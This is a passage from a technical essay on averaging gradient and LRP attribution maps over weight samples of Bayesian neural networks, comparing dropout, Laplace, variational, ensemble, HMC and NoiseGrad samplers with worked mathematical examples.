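The gradient qualifies because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Gradient times input also qualifies, because it multiplies the gradient by $x$, which is the same for every sample. Integrated Gradients qualifies if all samples share the same baseline $x'$, because averaging along the path and multiplying by $x - x'$ are both linear.

LRP-0, the basic rule of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, is less obvious because its definition refers to the weights. If $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ the weight from $j$ to a unit $k$ in the next layer, and $z_k$ the total input to $k$ including any constant term, then the relevance of $j$ is

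$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} R_k.$$

Suppose that $R_k = a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$ in the upper layer, as is true at the output. A ReLU unit that is on has $a_k = z_k$, so the denominator cancels. A unit that is off has no relevance to pass down. What remains is

$$R_j = a_j \sum_{k \text{ on}} w_{jk}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j},$$

which has the same form one layer down. Repeating the step until the input gives gradient times input, and the weights have dropped out except through $f$. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same cancellation for linear layers and points out a practical advantage: computing the map as gradient times input avoids dividing by numbers close to zero.

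ReLU networks have no gradient at the borders between their linear regions, which is why Bykov and colleagues state the result for "almost every" input. For any fixed weights, the borders take up no volume, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution lands on one with probability zero. This probability is still zero when the weights are drawn at random too, because it is zero for each setting of the weights. Therefore, for every input $x$ outside a set with no volume, the posterior probability of drawing a network with a border at $x$ is zero, and such networks can't affect the average.

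Exceptions exist. If the posterior gives equal probability to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, both samples have their border at 0. The mean function, $|x|/2$, has no derivative there, but most software would report an average gradient of 0. Something similar can happen in a network without bias terms when part of an image is exactly black.

### LRP rules that depend on the wiring

Other versions of LRP use the weights in ways that don't cancel. LRP-γ boosts positive weights, as in the formula that *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives for non-negative activations:

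$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)} R_k,$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The toy network from earlier shows the consequence. Its function has at least two wirings:

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

These give the same output at every input. At (2, 1), LRP-0 gives (6, −2) for both, but LRP-γ with $\gamma = 1$ gives (4, 0) for the first and (4.8, −0.8) for the second. The LRP-γ map therefore depends on how the network computes the function, not only on the function itself.

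The LRP-γ map of the mean function is therefore undefined until someone specifies a network that computes the mean, because two networks with the same outputs could have different maps. The natural choice is to run the sampled networks side by side and average their outputs. If the averaging step uses the basic rule, the map of this combined network is exactly the mean of the separate LRP-γ maps, because each network receives its own share of the output and propagates it as it would on its own.

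LRP-ε adds a small number ε to the denominators. This has the strongest effect on units with a small total input, and doubling the weights into a unit while halving those out of it changes the size of that input without changing the function. If ε is tiny, the map is close to LRP-0 and the exchange rule holds approximately. A larger ε moves the map further from LRP-0, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) deliberately uses 0.1 to get smoother maps.

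LRP-β, which handles positive and negative contributions separately, fails to be linear in a different way in the version studied in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025). This version starts the backward pass from 1 instead of from the output value, so the scores always add up to 1. Doubling the function therefore leaves the map unchanged, whereas a linear method would double it. The same objection applies to any procedure that rescales each map to a common range before averaging, though rescaling once after averaging does no harm.

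Bykov and colleagues used LRP-ε for their digit experiments and a mixture of LRP rules for ImageNet photographs. The theorem applies approximately to the digit maps if ε was small, but it doesn't apply to the photograph maps. The averages of the photograph maps still summarise what the sampled networks' maps have in common, but they have no guaranteed link to the mean function.

### Signed and magnitude averages

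BayesGrad itself also breaks the exchange rule, because it takes lengths before averaging and length is not linear. Let $g$ be the gradient for one atom, which varies from sample to sample, and let $\bar g = \mathbb{E}[g]$. Writing $g$ as $\bar g + (g - \bar g)$ and expanding the square gives

$$\|g\|^2 = \|\bar g\|^2 + 2\,\bar g^\top(g - \bar g) + \|g - \bar g\|^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero, since $g - \bar g$ does. Therefore

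$$\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(g).$$

The first term on the right is the squared slope of the mean function. The second, the trace of the covariance matrix, is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components, so it measures how much the gradient varies across samples. The pyridine scores are averages of squared lengths, so this identity applies to them exactly. It does not apply to unsquared lengths, but their average, $\mathbb{E}\|g\|$, is at least $\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|$ and at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2}$.

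Four weight samples and two features are enough to reverse a ranking:

| Feature | Gradients in the four samples | Signed average | Magnitude average | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 = 4 + 0 |
| B | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 3 | 9 = 0 + 9 |

The signed average ranks A first, and the magnitude average ranks B first. If feature B rises by 0.01, two networks raise their output by 0.03 and two lower it by 0.03, so the mean output doesn't change. B should therefore score zero in an explanation of the mean function, but rank above A if the aim is to find features that plausible networks respond to. The magnitude average alone can't distinguish a feature that all the networks use in the same way from one that they use in opposite ways. Computing the signed average as well distinguishes them and adds almost no computation, since both averages use the same gradients.

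Noise also affects the two averages differently. Suppose a feature is irrelevant and its gradient varies between samples as a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Over 100 independent samples, the signed average has a typical size of $0.08s$, but the magnitude average is about $0.8s$. Magnitude averaging therefore makes the scores of irrelevant features steadier without making them small. This can still improve a ranking, because a single unusually large gradient no longer pushes an irrelevant atom to the top. That may be part of why BayesGrad did better on pyridine.

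A natural check would be to average the gradient vectors before taking the length, which gives the size of the mean function's gradient. Akita and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of BayesGrad's advantage came from the mean function and how much from disagreement among the samples. The check would work for dropout samples because they share the same atom vectors. Separately trained networks learn their own atom vectors, so the first component in one network does not correspond to the first component in another. Averaging signed gradients across these networks would therefore be meaningless, although their lengths remain comparable apart from differences in scale.

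Magnitude averages are still in use. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) uses heatmaps to explain Bayesian versions of deepfake detectors. Each heatmap combines the network's internal feature maps, weighting each one by its gradient magnitude, scaled by the model's confidence and averaged over samples. The exchange rule does not apply to heatmaps built this way.

### Logits and probabilities

By the exchange rule, a signed average of gradients explains the mean of whichever output we differentiate. The two obvious choices for a classifier are the logits $z_c$, which are the unnormalised class scores, and the softmax probabilities $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, so the average explains either the mean logit or the mean probability.

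The standard Bayesian prediction is the mean probability, which *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) calls the Bayesian model average. The mean logit can favour a different class. Suppose four sampled networks answer a yes-or-no question, each with a single logit $z$ and a "yes" probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. One network has $z = 4$ and $p = 0.98$, and the other three each have $z = -1$ and $p = 0.27$. The mean logit is 0.25, which favours "yes", but the mean probability is 0.45, which favours "no".

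The maps can disagree as well. Let the logit gradient be (4, 0) in the confident network and (0, 1) in each of the other three. The gradient of a probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit, and this factor is 0.018 for the confident network and 0.197 for each of the others. The average logit gradient is (1, 0.75), so the first feature has the larger attribution. The average probability gradient is (0.018, 0.147), so the second feature has the larger attribution, by a factor of eight. Both maps are accurate. A small change in the first feature moves the mean logit more than the same change in the second, but it hardly moves the mean probability because the confident network's probability barely changes with its logit.

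Logarithms add another possibility. Let $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$ be the mean probability of the chosen class. Since $\nabla p_m = p_m \nabla \log p_m$,

$$\nabla \log \bar p = \frac{\nabla \bar p}{\bar p} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p_m}{\sum_{l} p_l}\,\nabla \log p_m.$$

Each sample counts in proportion to the probability it assigns to the chosen class. In the example, the confident network gets a weight of 0.55 and each of the others gets 0.15. A plain average of the log-probability gradients would give all four networks a weight of 0.25, but that average is the gradient of the mean log-probability rather than of the log of the mean probability.

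| Function explained | How to combine the samples' gradients | Map in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | Average the logit gradients | (1, 0.75) |
| Mean probability | Average the probability gradients | (0.018, 0.147) |
| Log of the mean probability | Weight the log-probability gradients by $p_m$ | (0.039, 0.330) |
| Mean log-probability | Average the log-probability gradients | (0.018, 0.548) |

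The second and third maps differ only by the factor $1/\bar p$, so as heatmaps of a single input they look identical. For one network, the gradient of $\log p$ is likewise a rescaled copy of the gradient of $p$. This fits the preliminary tests in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), where, with few exceptions, maps based on log-probabilities did not noticeably differ from maps based on probabilities. With several networks, the choice matters because averaging the logs gives a different map from taking the log of the average.

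Logits have a further weakness when there are several classes. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by altering a classifier so that activity in one corner of a late layer shifts all the logits equally. The change badly distorted the logit heatmaps but did not affect the predictions or the probability heatmaps.

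The likelihood depends only on the probabilities, so the training data can't rule out such shifts, and each posterior sample may have a different one. If the last layer's weights have a Gaussian prior centred on zero, a shift and its opposite are equally probable. A signed average over many samples from the exact posterior therefore cancels the shifts, while a magnitude average retains them.

Probability maps avoid the problem by comparing classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves for Grad-CAM, another gradient-based heatmap method, a formula that also holds for plain gradients:

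$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{k \ne c} p_k\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k).$$

Anything that raises all the logits equally cancels in the differences. The drawback is that when $p_c$ is close to 1, all the other $p_k$ are close to 0 and the whole map shrinks, as it did for the confident network in the example.

In experiments, attributing logits tends to locate the relevant features better than attributing probabilities. Akita and colleagues differentiated the score before the final sigmoid, which converts it to a probability, because differentiating after it gave worse results. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found better localisation with logits, both for gradient-based methods and for methods that integrate gradients along a path. But the choice also depends on what is being explained. For a Bayesian classifier's averaged probability,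 only the gradients of the probabilities average to the right map.

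## Where the weight samples come from

Because the exact posterior is intractable, every weight-space average uses samples from a substitute distribution, $q(W)$. The exchange rule for signed gradients holds for any such distribution, so the averaged map explains the mean of the networks that $q$ produces. If the posterior would produce different networks, the map still explains $q$'s mean accurately, but not the posterior's.

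The earlier example with two equal features shows how the substitutes differ. The model is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so its gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, and the training data constrain only the sum of the weights. Suppose the data fix this sum at 2 to within about 0.1, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exact posterior is then centred very close to (1, 1). Each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71 and their correlation is −0.99, so (1.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 1.6) are both typical maps.

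### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting: at every training step, it switches off each unit in a layer with probability $p$. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. If $M$ is the trained weight matrix of a layer, one sample is

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-p),$$

so the weights that read from a switched-off unit become zero. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) interprets each such draw as a sample from an approximate posterior, and training with dropout as the step that fits the approximation.

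Each sample is the same trained network with a random subset of its weights set to zero. In the example, training with 50% dropout on the two features and no other penalty gives $M = (4/3, 4/3)$. The four equally likely samples are (4/3, 4/3), (4/3, 0), (0, 4/3) and (0, 0). None has weights that add up to 2, and the average map is (2/3, 2/3) instead of (1, 1).

Many networks have dropout in only some layers. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) describes this as mixing point estimates with Bayesian ones. Bykov and colleagues used dropout samples of a pretrained VGG-16 for their ImageNet maps in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*. The standard VGG-16 has dropout only near the output, so every sample shares the same convolutional filters, and the sampled maps can differ only in how the last layers combine the filters' outputs.

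Critics have raised several objections to the Bayesian interpretation, the most practical of which concerns the amount of data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proved that duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, whereas an exact posterior would narrow. In the example, four copies of the data would halve the exact posterior's uncertainty about the sum, from 0.10 to 0.05.

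Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already offered a partial remedy in *Concrete Dropout*. They conceded that a fixed dropout rate is a kind of degeneracy and proposed learning the rate along with the weights. On synthetic data, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Osband and colleagues accepted that learning the rate improves the approximation as data accumulate, but noted that there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close it gets to exact inference.

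Fitting an approximate posterior usually means minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Another objection is that this divergence is undefined for dropout, which puts all its probability on a finite set of weights to which the true posterior gives none (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018, *Variational Bayesian dropout*). The paper also showed that adding a little noise to the dropout samples, or rounding both distributions to a grid, leads to the same well-defined training objective in the limit. Whether that objective produces a good approximation remained an open question.

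Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, went further and called the method essentially non-Bayesian. In a regression with ten weights, dropout allowed only 1,024 functions, and the true one was not among them, so it had probability zero. That test is harsh, since a deep ensemble or any other finite set of networks would fail it too. Their stronger point is that dropout's distribution over weights has many separate peaks even when the posterior has only one. If the attribution maps from dropout samples fall into clusters, the clusters may therefore come from the dropout masks rather than the data.

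### Gaussians around one solution

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. It fits a Gaussian whose curvature matches that of the log posterior at the trained weights $\hat W$. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log p(D \mid W) - \log p(W)$ at $\hat W$, a sample is

$$W = \hat W + H^{-1/2}\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

Weights that the data determine tightly have high curvature and barely move.

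The matrix $H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, or $10^{14}$ entries for a network with ten million weights. The diagonal version keeps only each weight's own curvature $h_i$ and draws $W_i = \hat W_i + \varepsilon_i/\sqrt{h_i}$. The Kronecker-factored version (KFAC) treats the layers as independent but approximates the correlations within each one. It describes a layer's curvature with two smaller matrices, $A$ for the inputs of the layer and $G$ for the derivatives at its outputs. Once these include the number of training examples and the prior, a sample for layer $\ell$ is

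$$W_\ell = \hat W_\ell + G^{-1/2}\,E\,A^{-1/2},$$

where $E$ is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 69 billion entries, while $A$ and $G$ together have about half a million.

Variational inference chooses a family of distributions and adjusts its parameters to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{q}[\log p(D \mid W)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big).$$

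The first term rewards samples that fit the data, and the second penalises departures from the prior. The usual choice, called mean-field, gives each weight its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, and a sample is $\mu_i + s_i\varepsilon_i$.

Both the diagonal Laplace approximation and the mean-field family ignore correlations between weights. In the example they give the same result, two independent weights with standard deviations of 0.1 instead of 0.71, because changing one weight alone quickly worsens the fit. Every sampled map is then close to (1, 1). The signed average is still right, but the average square of each score falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the samples include no networks that rely mostly on one feature, even though such networks would also fit the data. KFAC can recover the correlation here because both weights are in one layer, but it would not capture a correlation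 between weights in different layers.

Allowing correlations between weights doesn't guarantee a better fit. On a ten-weight regression, Le Folgoc and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the exact posterior, where lower is better. The mean-field Gaussian, which has no correlations, scored 3.19. Gaussians with correlations of rank 2 and 4 did worse, at 3.80 and 4.25, while rank 10 did better, at 0.84.

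These Gaussians also surround a single solution. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) plotted the posterior density of an image classifier on a flat slice through three weight samples from a much more accurate method. The samples appeared to lie in three separate peaks. A Laplace or variational Gaussian would cover only one peak, so the average map would leave out any strategy found only in the others.

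### Ensembles and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A deep ensemble can reach several peaks because each network trains from its own random start. Each trained network counts equally as one sample. The method has no explicit prior, so the starting weights partly take its place. In the example, the features are equal, so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the ensemble reproduces the posterior almost exactly, but if it is 0.1, the scores vary by only 0.07. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, all the networks end up near (1, 1).

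To correct this, Osband and colleagues proposed adding noise to each network's training labels and penalising the distance of its weights from a random draw from the prior, instead of from zero. They proved that each network trained this way is an exact posterior sample for a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, but there is no such proof for deep networks.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces samples from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. Each step gives the particle a random push, simulates its path, and accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation. However, one set of samples for a small image classifier took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

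Izmailov and colleagues used those samples as a reference for methods that need less computation. They compared predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using total variation. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, averaged here over the test images.

| Method | Same top class as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|
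| One trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| A separate HMC run | 94.0% | 0.074 |

Ensembles, which many people consider non-Bayesian, came closer to the HMC reference than the variational method. But the comparison covers only predictions, and networks that agree on predictions can still differ in their maps. For example, networks with the maps (2, 0) and (0, 2) make identical predictions whenever the two features are equal. The HMC reference is also less reliable for weights than for predictions. Separate runs agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but they clearly sampled different distributions for some weights.

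More accurate sampling may even make some maps worse. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the HMC networks scored 70.9%, against 77.0% for the deep ensemble. One possible reason, which also matters for attribution, is that the training data contain no information about some weights. If a pixel is black in every training image, and black is coded as zero, the weights applied to it keep their prior distribution, so every exact sample gives the pixel an arbitrary gradient. These gradients cancel in a signed average over many samples, but averaging their magnitudes would highlight the pixel. Training with weight decay instead pushes these weights towards zero.

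In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov and colleagues compared the average maps directly, using 100 LRP maps per image and small networks that classified digits pasted onto photographs. The share of positive relevance that fell on the digit was 0.94 for an ensemble, 0.91 for dropout and 0.85 for a Laplace approximation. A single map computed from the mean weights already scored 0.92 for dropout and 0.85 for Laplace, so on this measure the choice of trained network mattered more than the averaging.

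### NoiseGrad's sampler

NoiseGrad needs no special training and no curvature. It multiplies every weight of a finished network by its own random number:

$$W_i = \hat W_i\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal N(1, \sigma^2).$$

To choose $\sigma$, one raises the noise until the network has lost about 5% of its margin over chance. Bykov and colleagues define the loss as

$$\mathrm{AD}(\sigma) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\sigma) - \mathrm{ACC}(\infty)}{\mathrm{ACC}(0) - \mathrm{ACC}(\infty)},$$

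where $\mathrm{ACC}(\sigma)$ is the accuracy at noise level $\sigma$ and $\mathrm{ACC}(\infty)$ is chance. One of their digit classifiers had a test accuracy of 98.5%. With ten classes, chance is 10%, so the margin is 88.5 percentage points and 5% of it is 4.4 points. The right $\sigma$ is the one that brings accuracy down to 94.1%. A two-class network with 90% accuracy has a margin of only 40 points, so it should lose just 2.

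For the digit images, this rule gave $\sigma$ between about 0.2 and 0.4. The rule is based on the peak in localisation at about that loss of accuracy, so it selects noise that produces well-placed maps rather than noise that matches the width of a posterior.

Multiplicative noise gives each weight the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(W_i) = \sigma^2\,\hat W_i^2.$$

At $\sigma = 0.2$, a weight of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a weight of 0.01 has one of 0.002. The data may constrain the large weight tightly and the small one hardly at all, in which case the small weight would vary more under the posterior. A weight of exactly zero stays at zero, so the noise can't restore a connection that training or pruning removed. Weights also rarely change sign, because the noise factor would have to fall more than five standard deviations below its mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million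 draws.

In the equal-features example, suppose training ended at the weights (2, 0). Every NoiseGrad sample then has the form $(2\eta, 0)$, so the second feature always scores zero, even though it is as informative as the first.

Multiplicative noise does have one clear advantage over adding the same amount of noise to every weight. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Multiplicative noise gives the same distribution of functions before and after this rescaling, but noise of a fixed size does not.

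A short calculation also shows where any change in the signed average must come from. In a network without ReLUs or other nonlinear steps, each gradient is a sum over paths from input to output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The noise factors along a path are independent and have mean 1, so

$$\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{i \in \text{path}} \hat W_i\,\eta_i\Big] = \prod_{i \in \text{path}} \hat W_i.$$

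The average gradient map exactly equals the original map. In a real network, NoiseGrad can therefore change the signed average of the gradients only through the nonlinear steps, for example by changing which ReLUs are active.

Bykov and colleagues compared their sampler, NoiseGrad, with more established ones in two small experiments. The first was a regression with a single input variable, 250 training points and a network with two layers of 10 units. They drew 1,000 networks with HMC and applied diagonal and Kronecker-factored Laplace approximations. NoiseGrad's uncertainty bands looked similar to those from the other methods, though less precise. The second experiment used a ResNet-18 that recognised 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the NoiseGrad maps for two randomly chosen images differed only slightly from the maps of both Laplace versions, and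 the localisation scores were comparable.

These results support NoiseGrad as a low-compute substitute for Laplace sampling when the goal is an average map. They are weaker evidence about the posterior, because in both experiments the researchers tuned the noise levels so that NoiseGrad and the Laplace approximations performed about equally well. This tuning removes most differences in the overall width of the weight distributions. On the photographs, all the samplers were also centred on the same trained weights, and there was no HMC reference.

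### Whether NoiseGrad samples a posterior

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov and colleagues describe their samples as draws from a tempered posterior,

$$p_T(W \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid W)\,p(W)\big)^{1/T},$$

with a temperature $T$ above 1, which makes the distribution wider. They acknowledge that multiplicative noise is a crude approximation to it. Three of the four also wrote *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, whose 2025 version contrasts posterior sampling with NoiseGrad and describes the noise as "not tied to a Bayesian posterior".

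The later description is more accurate. Under a Laplace approximation, raising the temperature to $T$ multiplies every variance by $T$, so a weight with curvature $h_i$ has variance $T/h_i$ in the diagonal version. This equals NoiseGrad's variance only if

$$h_i\,\hat W_i^2 = \frac{T}{\sigma^2}$$

for every weight, and nothing in ordinary training makes that product constant. In the equal-features example with trained weights near (1, 1) and $\sigma = 0.2$, NoiseGrad gives both the sum of the weights and their difference a standard deviation of 0.28. The posterior values are 0.10 for the sum and 1.41 for the difference. Matching the sum would take a temperature of 8, and matching the difference would take 0.04. No single temperature describes the noise.

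Another possible defence comes from research on dropout. Gaussian dropout multiplies weights by Gaussian noise during training, which gives them a distribution of the same form, $\mathcal N(\theta, \alpha\theta^2)$. Its original Bayesian justification needed a prior proportional to $1/|w|$. Hron and colleagues showed that this prior generally gives no valid posterior, because the area under $1/|w|$ near zero is infinite and the likelihood doesn't vanish there, so the total probability can't be scaled to 1. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) avoids the problem by using a two-level prior instead. But this fix applies to networks trained with the noise, whereas NoiseGrad adds the noise after training.

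The line between posterior sampling and injected noise is still less sharp than the 2025 wording implies. Dropout at a fixed rate also has a hand-chosen spread, and Bykov and colleagues count it as posterior sampling, though they state that their conclusions depend on the chosen approximation. It is more useful to ask whether the data determine which weights vary and by how much. In Laplace and variational methods, the data determine both, within the limits of the Gaussian shape. In NoiseGrad, the data affect the spread only through the trained weights and the single number $\sigma$.

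### Which temperatures predict well

*NoiseGrad* cites *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) for the idea of a tempered posterior, but that paper's results favour lower temperatures. In its experiments, an image classifier on CIFAR-10 predicted much better at temperatures below 0.1 than at 1, and even at 0.0001 it beat both the ordinary posterior and a single trained network. For a network that judged whether film reviews were positive, the best range was about 0.01 to 0.2. A temperature of 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior to match. On synthetic data drawn from the model's own prior, the best temperature was 1, as theory predicts.

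Izmailov and colleagues disputed the need for cold posteriors. Using HMC on the same kind of film-review network, they got the best accuracy at a temperature of 1. They attributed the cold posterior effect on photographs largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. When they turned augmentation off in the original code, the advantage of low temperatures disappeared.

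Others accept the effect but deny that it conflicts with Bayesian reasoning. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that standard models greatly overestimate the rate of labelling errors in datasets like CIFAR-10, and that a lower temperature partly corrects for this. In Gaussian process regression, a simpler model than a neural network, any positive temperature gives a valid posterior under some other prior, but they found no exact equivalent for classification. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more broadly that cold posteriors are proper posteriors under a different prior and likelihood, and treats the benefit of cooling as a sign that the original posterior underfits. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) defends tempering as reasonable when one believes the model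 is wrong.

None of these results favours a temperature above 1 for prediction. NoiseGrad is designed to give up some accuracy to move decision boundaries closer to the input, so these results don't refute it, but the best distribution for prediction may differ from the best one for attribution maps. As the temperature approaches zero, a Laplace approximation shrinks to the trained weights, and its average map approaches the map of the point-estimate network. Someone who wants to explain a Bayesian classifier's actual predictions should therefore average maps over the same weight samples, at the same temperature, used to make those predictions.

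## The two averages worked out on small models

Some models are simple enough to give both averages exactly, without sampling.

### Linear and quadratic models

The linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ has gradient $w$ at every input, so averaging its gradient maps over input noise returns $w$ at any noise level.

Averaging over weights also gives a spread, as Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, show for Bayesian linear regression. Suppose the weights have the prior $\mathcal N(\mu_0, \Sigma_0)$ and the training labels contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and the labels in $y$, the posterior is a Gaussian with

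$$\Sigma = \left(\Sigma_0^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\tau^2}X^\top X\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \Sigma\left(\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0 + \tfrac{1}{\tau^2}X^\top y\right).$$

The average gradient map is $\mu$, and the score of feature $i$ has variance $\Sigma_{ii}$. Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its baseline value, so the score of feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i(x_i - x_i')$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}}\,|x_i - x_i'|$. The uncertainty grows with distance from the baseline, and a feature at its baseline value always scores zero.

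In the earlier example with two equal features, the data fix the sum of the weights at 2 to within 0.1. At the input (3, 3) with a zero baseline, each feature scores about 3 with a standard deviation of 2.1, but the total is 6 with a standard deviation of only 0.3. The data therefore determine the prediction much more precisely than its division between the features.

A Gaussian posterior peaks at its mean $\mu$, so if training finds that peak, the trained weights are $\mu$, and the plain gradient map and both averages are the same. If training stops at (2, 0), which fits the data equally well, averaging over input noise gives (2, 0), while the posterior average is still close to (1, 1).

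A ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, so small input noise should not change its gradient map. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, found this in a small network that predicts cars' fuel economy from nine features. When they added noise to the last layer's weights instead, the variance of the maps grew in proportion to the variance of the noise. This is almost guaranteed, because the gradient of such a network is a linear function of its last-layer weights. In their digit classifier, however, the gradient maps varied just as much under extremely small input noise as under larger noise, until they removed the ReLUs. The images' black backgrounds may have left many units exactly at their switching points, where any noise can switch them on or off.

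In a quadratic model, $f(x) = \tfrac12 x^\top A x + b \cdot x$ with $A$ symmetric, the gradient is $Ax + b$. Adding zero-mean noise $\varepsilon$ to the input changes the gradient to $Ax + b + A\varepsilon$. The maps for individual noisy inputs therefore differ, but the noise term averages to zero, so the expected map is still the gradient at $x$.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, derived the general pattern for smooth functions. In compact form, with $\Delta$ for the sum of the second derivatives over all features, it is

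$$\nabla f_\sigma = \nabla f + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta\nabla f + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,\Delta^2\nabla f + \dots$$

The first correction involves third derivatives of $f$, which are zero for a quadratic function. For $f(x) = x^3$, averaging over input noise raises the gradient from $3x^2$ to $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$.

Seo and colleagues' series doesn't support their conclusion that SmoothGrad fails to smooth the gradient. If the gradient oscillates as $\sin(kx)$, the series adds up to $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\sin(kx)$, so SmoothGrad smooths it by shrinking faster oscillations more. The series also breaks down for ReLU networks. Their higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the series implies that SmoothGrad changes nothing.

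Weight samples can change the map of a quadratic function. Take a unit that squares its input, $f(x) = \tfrac12(w \cdot x)^2$, with gradient $(w \cdot x)\,w$. Input noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but if the weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb E[w w^\top]\,x = (\mu \cdot x)\,\mu + \Sigma x.$$

For $\mu = (1, 0)$, $x = (1, 2)$ and independent weights with variance 0.25, the average map is (1.25, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). The second feature gets a positive score even though its mean weight is zero. The extra term, $\Sigma x$, also appears in a ReLU unit.

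### Gaussian processes

Gaussian process regression puts a probability distribution directly on functions instead of on weights. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances come from a kernel. A common choice is $k(x, x') = \exp(-\|x - x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, which makes the values at nearby inputs similar. If the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training inputs:

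$$m(x) = \sum_n \alpha_n\,k(x, x_n).$$

The derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so the average gradient map over the posterior is exactly $\nabla m(x)$, and there is also a formula for how much the maps vary around it. Butler and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients attributions also follow a Gaussian process, and derived their mean and variance for this kernel. Those formulas involve no functions more complicated than exponentials and the error function.

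Input noise also has an exact answer. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) derives it to predict a robot's movements when its current state is uncertain. Averaging over Gaussian noise turns each bump into

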